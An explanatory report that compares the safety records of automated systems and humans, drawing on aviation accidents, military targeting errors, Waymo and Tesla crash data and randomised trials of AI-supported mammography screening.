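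On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, met ice crystals that blocked the tubes measuring its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

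According to the 2012 final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA, the crew of Air France Flight 447 never recognized that the aircraft had stalled. It had been flying normally before the stall, and holding its attitude and engine power steady would probably have been enough to prevent it. The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. The computer treated its measurements as invalid when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The co-pilots had also not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

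Investigators could call the autopilot's disconnection a failure of the automation, because it stopped flying the aircraft, or a success, because it disconnected as designed when the data became unreliable. The disconnection would have been harmless if the pilots had responded well, but they would not have made their error if the autopilot had kept flying.

The number of handovers is a more useful measure of exposure here than flights or hours. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which aircraft of the same family lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and the crew kept control in all of them. One loss of control in 14 handovers is a failure rate of 7 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 30 percent. The true rate may well be lower, because the bureau could study only events with adequate records. But even a few percent would be far higher than the accident rate per flight,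 which is low mainly because such handovers are rare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software took partial control from the pilots without their knowledge. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

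Three crews are known to have faced MCAS acting on false sensor data:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Switched off the electric motor that moves the tail | Landed safely |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018, same aircraft | The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly | 189 deaths |
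| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | Switched off the motor, could not turn the tail by hand at high speed, and switched it on again | 157 deaths |

The first crew's success shows that pilots could overcome the fault. But the crew did not report it fully, which contributed to the loss of the aircraft the next morning, when it flew again with the same faulty sensor.

The official investigators disagreed about how to divide the blame. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, its certification, maintenance and the crew's response. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Someone counting human errors would therefore classify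 the second crash differently depending on whose findings they used.

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that the pilots would stop a malfunction of MCAS. The Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the tail moved, but not when a faulty sensor also set off other alarms. The false reading that triggered MCAS also produced a stall warning and conflicting speed readings, so the failures were correlated, with the pilots most likely to fail when the automation did.

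After the first crash, the FAA similarly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly once they knew the procedure. Even with that assumption, its risk analysis, which a congressional committee published in December 2019, predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The Ethiopian crew was the only one of the three to fly after the FAA had issued the procedure. One crash does not disprove a 1 percent failure rate, but if that rate was right, the crash was a one-in-100 event.

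### Automation that takes over when the pilot cannot

Some automated systems have a better-supported record of preventing accidents than most people do. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, compares a fighter's projected path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to hit the ground and has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

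Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) differ, and none is clearly dated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives the highest count, 15 aircraft (12 F-16s and three F-22s). The current total may be higher.

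Much of the evidence that an aircraft would have crashed without Auto GCAS comes from physics. Investigators can use its recorded speed, height and angle of descent to calculate when it would have hit the ground, and they can often also tell whether the pilot was in any condition to prevent the crash. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a cockpit display recording of one such case, the system's fourth confirmed save.

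Popular Science reported on two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada under high acceleration. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. The Air Force Safety Center credited it with saving both pilots, but added that they woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. This leaves some doubt about whether the system was needed, since they might conceivably have woken in time without it. But an aircraft descending at 600 feet per second would cover 2,600 feet in just over four seconds, so a pilot would have had to wake and react almost at once.

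The published counts of saves are not enough to calculate the system's reliability, because they do not include needless activations, crashes that the system failed to prevent, or the hours that equipped aircraft have flown. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, which is a design requirement and not a measured rate. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground is also not a measured rate but an estimate of the system's potential.

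Auto GCAS and MCAS both override the pilot, so automation alone cannot explain the difference in their records. Auto GCAS has a narrow task with a clear physical definition of failure, acts only at the last moment, and returns control once the aircraft is climbing. MCAS could act repeatedly on one false reading while the pilots were flying correctly. Missile warning, like ground collision avoidance, involves tracking an object's path, but it also requires deciding whether a launch is an attack.

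### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings showed the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and had identified itself as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

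The US Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected attack may have played a major part. The equipment was also partly at fault, because its large display did not show altitude and operators had to work out the trend from changing numbers on a smaller screen. An operator had also apparently left a selector pointed at the airport and picked up a military code from another aircraft. Fogarty recommended improving the displays.

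David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had been watching the same aircraft and had judged that it was not a threat. His account shows that the available data allowed a correct judgement, but not how most officers would have done aboard the Vincennes, since his ship was not under the same pressure.

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer made the initial error and the operators did not stop it. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies incoming objects. During the invasion of Iraq, it classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and ten days later it mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Patriot crews shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the criteria for recognizing anti-radar missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's identification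 signal was probably not working, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The shootdowns are thus examples of automation bias.

The Board also reported how many opportunities for error the system had, which most accounts omit. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and its error rate per opportunity was tiny. But real threats were so rare that crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two of the 11 targets they engaged in total, or nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft.

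On the Vincennes, Aegis measured the aircraft's path correctly, but nobody tested whether it could have judged the aircraft's intent, so the incident is not evidence that the Navy should have let the machine decide. The Patriot case shows that a person adds little protection when they have a minute to decide, little independent information and training to trust the computer. It does not show that human review is worthless in general.

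### The school in Minab

In the most recent case, which is still in dispute, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That finding concerns legal responsibility and does not identify which part of the targeting process failed.

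The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. According to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg also cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. That headline and the French *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* both present one of several contributing factors as the cause. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) adds that people ignored warnings.

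Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if both statements are true, over-reliance on AI could have contributed, because a person can approve a target without checking it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so press accounts of the review remain the main evidence.

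Even a published review would need to establish what human analysts would have done without Maven. If they had used the same old images and recommended the same site, the decisive failure was in the data. If they would have spent hours on the target and noticed the school, the speed of the system, or the decision to rely on it, removed a check that would have worked. Staffing cuts could also have weakened that check, whether or not the military used AI.

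One bad strike also doesn't establish an error rate. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy in Focus. One error in 13,500 would be a very low rate, but that figure would be justified only if investigators had examined the other strikes and found no mistakes. Comparing Maven with human targeting would also require the error rate of strikes planned without it, against similar targets and at a similar pace.

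## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

Driving has much better public records than military targeting. Police forces record millions of crashes a year, governments estimate how far people drive, and Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent company, publishes its mileage. These figures allow the largest direct comparison of a machine with people on a dangerous task.

Commentators still draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. Zipper (2026), in the Bloomberg essay *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the question open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that it is settled, because Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile is about a tenth of the human rate. The latest figures strongly support The Argument on injuries but do not yet show whether the cars are involved in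 fewer deaths.

### Waymo's record in numbers of crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of 57, and about 180 crashes with any injury instead of 1,020. The table shows the number of serious crashes in each area, calculated from Waymo's rates and mileage.

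| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 271.3 | 57 | 3 |

Chance can easily double or halve a count as small as three. But even if the fleet's true average were nine serious crashes over this distance, about the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, it would still have about 85 percent fewer than human drivers. The results for single cities are less certain. The fleet had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about 15 percent of the time.

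### Making the comparison fair

Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Human drivers report less consistently, and NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. The estimate is national and may not fit every city, but even without the adjustment, Waymo would have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious crashes because it lacks an estimate of how many go unreported. This probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

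A second correction is to count the vehicles in human drivers' crashes, rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. Waymo's figures are for its own vehicles in crashes, so the human figures must be for vehicles too. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

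Crash risk also varies by street, so Waymo uses human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated human injury-crash rates for whole urban areas. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles nearly match the study's. The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 4.6 injury crashes per million miles. The study's figure is 1.3 because its area includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

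City centres have more crashes, so Waymo's weighting is reasonable. But if the wider area were the right comparison, Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco would be about 64 percent below the human rate, rather than 90 percent. Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if taxis drive late more often than other cars do, the omission makes Waymo look worse.

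The last choice is which drivers to use as the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, because it is meant to show how the cars change the safety of today's roads. A comparison with only sober, attentive drivers would show whether the software drives better than a competent person, but nobody can calculate this from crash records because the number of miles such people drive is unknown.

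If, hypothetically, impaired and inattentive drivers accounted for half of the serious crashes but only a tenth of the miles, other drivers would have had about 32 serious crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with 57 for all human drivers. Waymo's 3 would still be about 90 percent fewer than that. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since over 25 million miles Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

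### An independent count

Waymo's own researchers produced much of the early evidence. Teoh and colleagues tested that evidence with a different method. They asked which of the driverless cars' crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter because these were on private property, happened under manual control or were not really crashes, as when a parking gate came down on a car. That left 736, including some with a safety driver on board. After reading each description, the researchers judged 159 (22 percent) to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

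| Area | Waymo's reportable crashes | Million miles | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3% higher |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is nearly meaningless by itself. Human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance, and Waymo's true rate could have been between an eighth of theirs and almost four times theirs. Waymo's later figures for Austin, based on 21 million miles, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

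Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the filings allow a rough check. Police involvement appears in the filings for 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 68 percent of the reportable ones. Using police involvement as the test would have given the researchers about 180 crashes instead of 159. Assuming Waymo's count rose in proportion, its crash rate would be 64 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent.

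The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. It also cannot show whether other companies' cars are safe. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 reportable crashes without a driver in the car, but the researchers did not have its mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate.

### Towing, empty cars and operators' wording

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every operator. The study also identifies several biases in the federal crash reports.

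Treating a tow as a sign of a severe crash makes driverless cars look worse than they are, because operators often have a car towed when it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Tow trucks took away only the driverless car in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for people. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained. Waymo's headline figures avoid this problem because they count injuries and airbag deployments, not tows.

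Empty cars bias the comparison in the opposite direction. About half of the driverless cars in crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the crashes Jang compared, injuries occurred in 66 percent of those involving human drivers and 28 percent of those involving driverless cars, but the figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44 percent. Empty cars thus explain about 42 percent of the gap in severity. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82 percent. Empty seats therefore cannot account for most of the improvement.

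A subtler problem is that the operators write the crash descriptions in the reports. Jang had an AI model work out from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which separate data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions when they found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. However, Jang reached a similar conclusion from the contact data alone. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

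### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a comparison of death rates, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful one. News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding SUV caused a pile-up that included an empty, stopped Waymo (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and landed in the path of another car (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

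The first two fatal crashes happened during the period in which Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how many to expect over that distance. In the same cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six per 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If one crash had been overlooked, the probability of a count that low would be 15 percent. The estimate of six is also not adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives.

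None of the three reports suggests that the Waymo started the crash. But it would be wrong to exclude these crashes for that reason unless the expected six also excluded crashes in which the human driver was blameless.

Kalra and Paddock's test of 275 million miles without a death no longer applies because there have been deaths, so the comparison must now use the numbers of fatal crashes. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, their formula would require about 560 million miles for this comparison. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach the required total around the end of 2027.

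Until then, the case for fewer deaths rests on data on less severe crashes. Waymo argues that its software avoids or reduces the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunkenness and distraction. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the improvement varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. They were in nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could be due to chance. If deaths come mainly from the types of crash that have fallen least, the death rate will fall less than the injury rate.

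### Mistakes that people seldom make

Driverless cars can also fail in ways that are rare among people and that barely show up in average crash rates. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

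In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not approved for freeways. It stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out such crashes because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The contact rule matches the way police count vehicles, so it treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it omits harm that a badly stopped car causes to others without being touched.

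A fault that affects many cars at once because they run the same software is even more serious. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

An invented example shows how such a fault could outweigh a good record. Suppose a fleet covers Waymo's distance with one death, where human drivers would have caused six, but a shared fault kills 50 people once every billion miles on average. Including that fault, the fleet would average about 15 deaths over that distance, more than twice the human figure. Yet there is a three in four chance that the fault would not have appeared so far, and the fleet would then have recorded over 80 percent fewer deaths than expected from human drivers.

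### The freeway faults of 2026

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a real but much milder example of a shared fault. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, almost its whole fleet, after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Similar incidents continued, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

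The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Another Waymo had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California. It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo says that none of the incidents led to a collision or an injury (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

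The pauses are consistent with Waymo's record on city streets, but they show that this record could not establish how reliable the same software would be on a different kind of road. They also show an advantage and a drawback of running the same software in every car. Waymo could withdraw every car from the freeways within days, which no authority could do with careless human drivers, and it can send a repair to the whole fleet. But a repair that fails may fail in every car. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that some of the cars' problems persisted after a software fix.

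Software updates also make the record harder to interpret. Jang's (2026) study of insurance pricing, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk, whereas the population of human drivers changes only gradually. Waymo combines all of its releases in its figures because, it says, separating them would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons. A recent release could therefore be worse than earlier ones even if the average is good.

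### Supervised systems such as Tesla Autopilot

Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, although remote staff can advise them in unusual situations. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while a human driver supervises and stays ready to take over. Tesla has published the average number of miles per crash with Autopilot on, next to a much lower number for American drivers in general, but this comparison is far weaker than Waymo's.

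Autopilot's crash rate looks better than that of human drivers partly because drivers tend to use Autopilot on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that every car, with or without Autopilot, crashes once in 4 million miles on freeways and once in 1 million on other roads. If Autopilot does 90 percent of its driving on freeways and people do 30 percent of theirs there, Autopilot will average 3.1 million miles per crash and people 1.3 million. Autopilot would seem more than twice as safe even though it made no difference to safety.

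The published figure also credits the software with the driver's corrections. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 999 of every 1,000, the cars would crash once every 10 million miles. That would be an excellent result for the driver and the software together, but the software alone would crash a thousand times as often. The lists of deaths involving Autopilot that critics cite are no better as a measure, because they do not include the miles driven or a comparable human rate.

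A crash may also go uncounted if the driver takes over just before it. NHTSA therefore includes crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the last 30 seconds. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) applies the same rule to vehicles with more advanced automation. But crash data cannot show how many of the automation's mistakes drivers corrected in time.

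Human supervision can itself cause errors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of monitoring an automated car wears down attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In January 2026, the safety driver of a May Mobility automated vehicle fell asleep in Atlanta with a hand resting on the steering wheel. According to Understanding AI, the hand kept the vehicle from steering, and the vehicle hit a fire hydrant.

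An officer who checks a computer's missile warnings is in much the same position as a driver supervising Autopilot, so Autopilot's record is more relevant to that arrangement than Waymo's. A useful study would compare driving with Autopilot under human supervision to ordinary driving on the same roads. To judge the software alone, researchers would also need to know how often drivers corrected its mistakes and how many of those corrections prevented a crash.

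## Controlled studies of medical diagnosis

Medical researchers can compare how doctors perform with and without AI, whereas researchers cannot tell from crash records how drivers who supervise Autopilot would have done without it. Doctors diagnose many similar cases and usually learn later whether they were right, from a biopsy or because the patient stays healthy for years. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to doctors who work with or without AI. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the results don't need adjustments like those for streets, drivers and unreported crashes that complicate Waymo's figures.

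Much of the best evidence comes from mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer. Like missile warning, it involves searching ambiguous data for a rare danger. Fewer than one in 100 women screened have cancer.

### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their scans read in one of two ways, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

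In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists could see the score and, on the riskiest 30 percent of scans, marks on suspicious areas. They were also told to call back women in the riskiest 1 percent for more tests, unless the program was obviously wrong.

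The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the percentages.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
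| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, a difference of 11 cancers. Chance alone typically separates two counts of this size by about 13, so the difference could be due to chance, although ecancer attributes it to AI. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the range in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women.

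The trial showed that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse than the old method by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers, after weighing the harm of extra cancers against the reduction in radiologists' work. AI support passed because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18 percent, but it would have failed with a margin of 15 percent.

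Even an 18 percent rise in interval cancers could mean a larger percentage rise in missed cancers, because many interval cancers were not visible at the last screening. According to ecancer, radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 percent of them. If radiologists could have spotted a quarter of the control group's 93 interval cancers, about 23 were misses. An 18 percent rise would add 17 cancers, and if all of those were also misses, misses would have risen by over 70 percent. The confidence interval is equally compatible with a large fall in misses.

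The evidence that AI support improved detection is stronger. Sensitivity was almost seven percentage points higher, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time, with no measurable increase in false alarms. However, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Many of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have caught, and some may never have caused harm. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI did not measure unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

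MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. It therefore addresses whether a whole process fails less often with AI in it, not how AI compares with a doctor. The program mostly replaced second readers. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 44 percent fewer with AI. The trial cannot show how much of the result came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to call back the riskiest 1 percent. Jessie Gommers, its first author, told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

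The result may also depend on the setting, since all the scans came from one make of X-ray machine, one program scored them, and most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The radiologists also knew which group each scan belonged to, which may have affected how carefully they read it.

### AI alone against readers alone

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 1,258 readers with those of a commercial program from the company Lunit. The study used 600 difficult cases that British screening staff read as a routine test of their skills. Lunit funded the study but had no part in carrying it out.

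The average reader found 87.5 percent of the breasts with cancer. When Taib and colleagues set the program's threshold so that it found the same share, it raised fewer false alarms. Of the 882 healthy breasts, the average reader wrongly flagged 184 and the program 107, which means they correctly cleared 79.2 percent and 87.9 percent. When the researchers instead matched the false alarm rates, the program found 92.1 percent of the breasts with cancer, but its lead over the average reader fell just short of statistical significance.

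The program failed to locate 13 of the 328 tumours. Most of these were hard for people too. The median share of readers who missed each one was 63 percent, but for about a quarter of the 13 it was 42 percent or less. The program also sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason. Only 9 percent of readers missed one aggressive tumour, but the program gave it a score of 7, below the threshold of 10 for calling a woman back. It gave 15 to another area of the same breast that few or no readers found suspicious. A test that measured only recall decisions would count this as a success, although doctors might then have taken a biopsy from the wrong place.

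A different program did much worse on a similar test. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, set the threshold of a program from the French company Hera-MI so that its sensitivity matched the average of five radiologists. The program cleared 71.5 percent of healthy cases, while the radiologists cleared 84.5 percent. One radiologist found more cancers than the program and cleared 90.8 percent of healthy cases. A claim that AI reads scans better than people is therefore incomplete without the name of the program and a description of the readers.

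Both studies compared a program with single readers, whereas European screening normally uses two. They also withheld the women's earlier scans, which radiologists normally use to spot changes.

### How rarity changes what people report

About a quarter of the breasts in Taib and colleagues' test had cancer, far more than in real screening. Researchers enrich tests this way because a realistic sample would need thousands of healthy scans to include a few cancers. But people behave differently when what they are looking for is common.

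In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and found that they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

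Wolfe later helped to test radiologists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of scans with cancer at about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing that it was an experiment, and missed only 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. The comparison is imperfect because the two readings differed in setting as well as in the frequency of cancer, but the researchers argue that radiologists would, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

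Rarity seems to change people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognize one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not consistently decline. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, so the published research may exaggerate the effect.

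Some evidence also suggests that the effect is avoidable. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of these misses are hasty responses, which people can correct if they have the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was easy.

Enriched tests can therefore make people look better at finding cancers, and worse at clearing healthy patients, than they are in practice. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used enriched sets of scans in which radiologists had wanted to recall 43 percent of cases on average. In MASAI, radiologists recalled about 2 percent of women. Most of the gap is due to the larger number of cancers and difficult cases in the enriched sets, but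 readers who expect cancer may also be quicker to report it.

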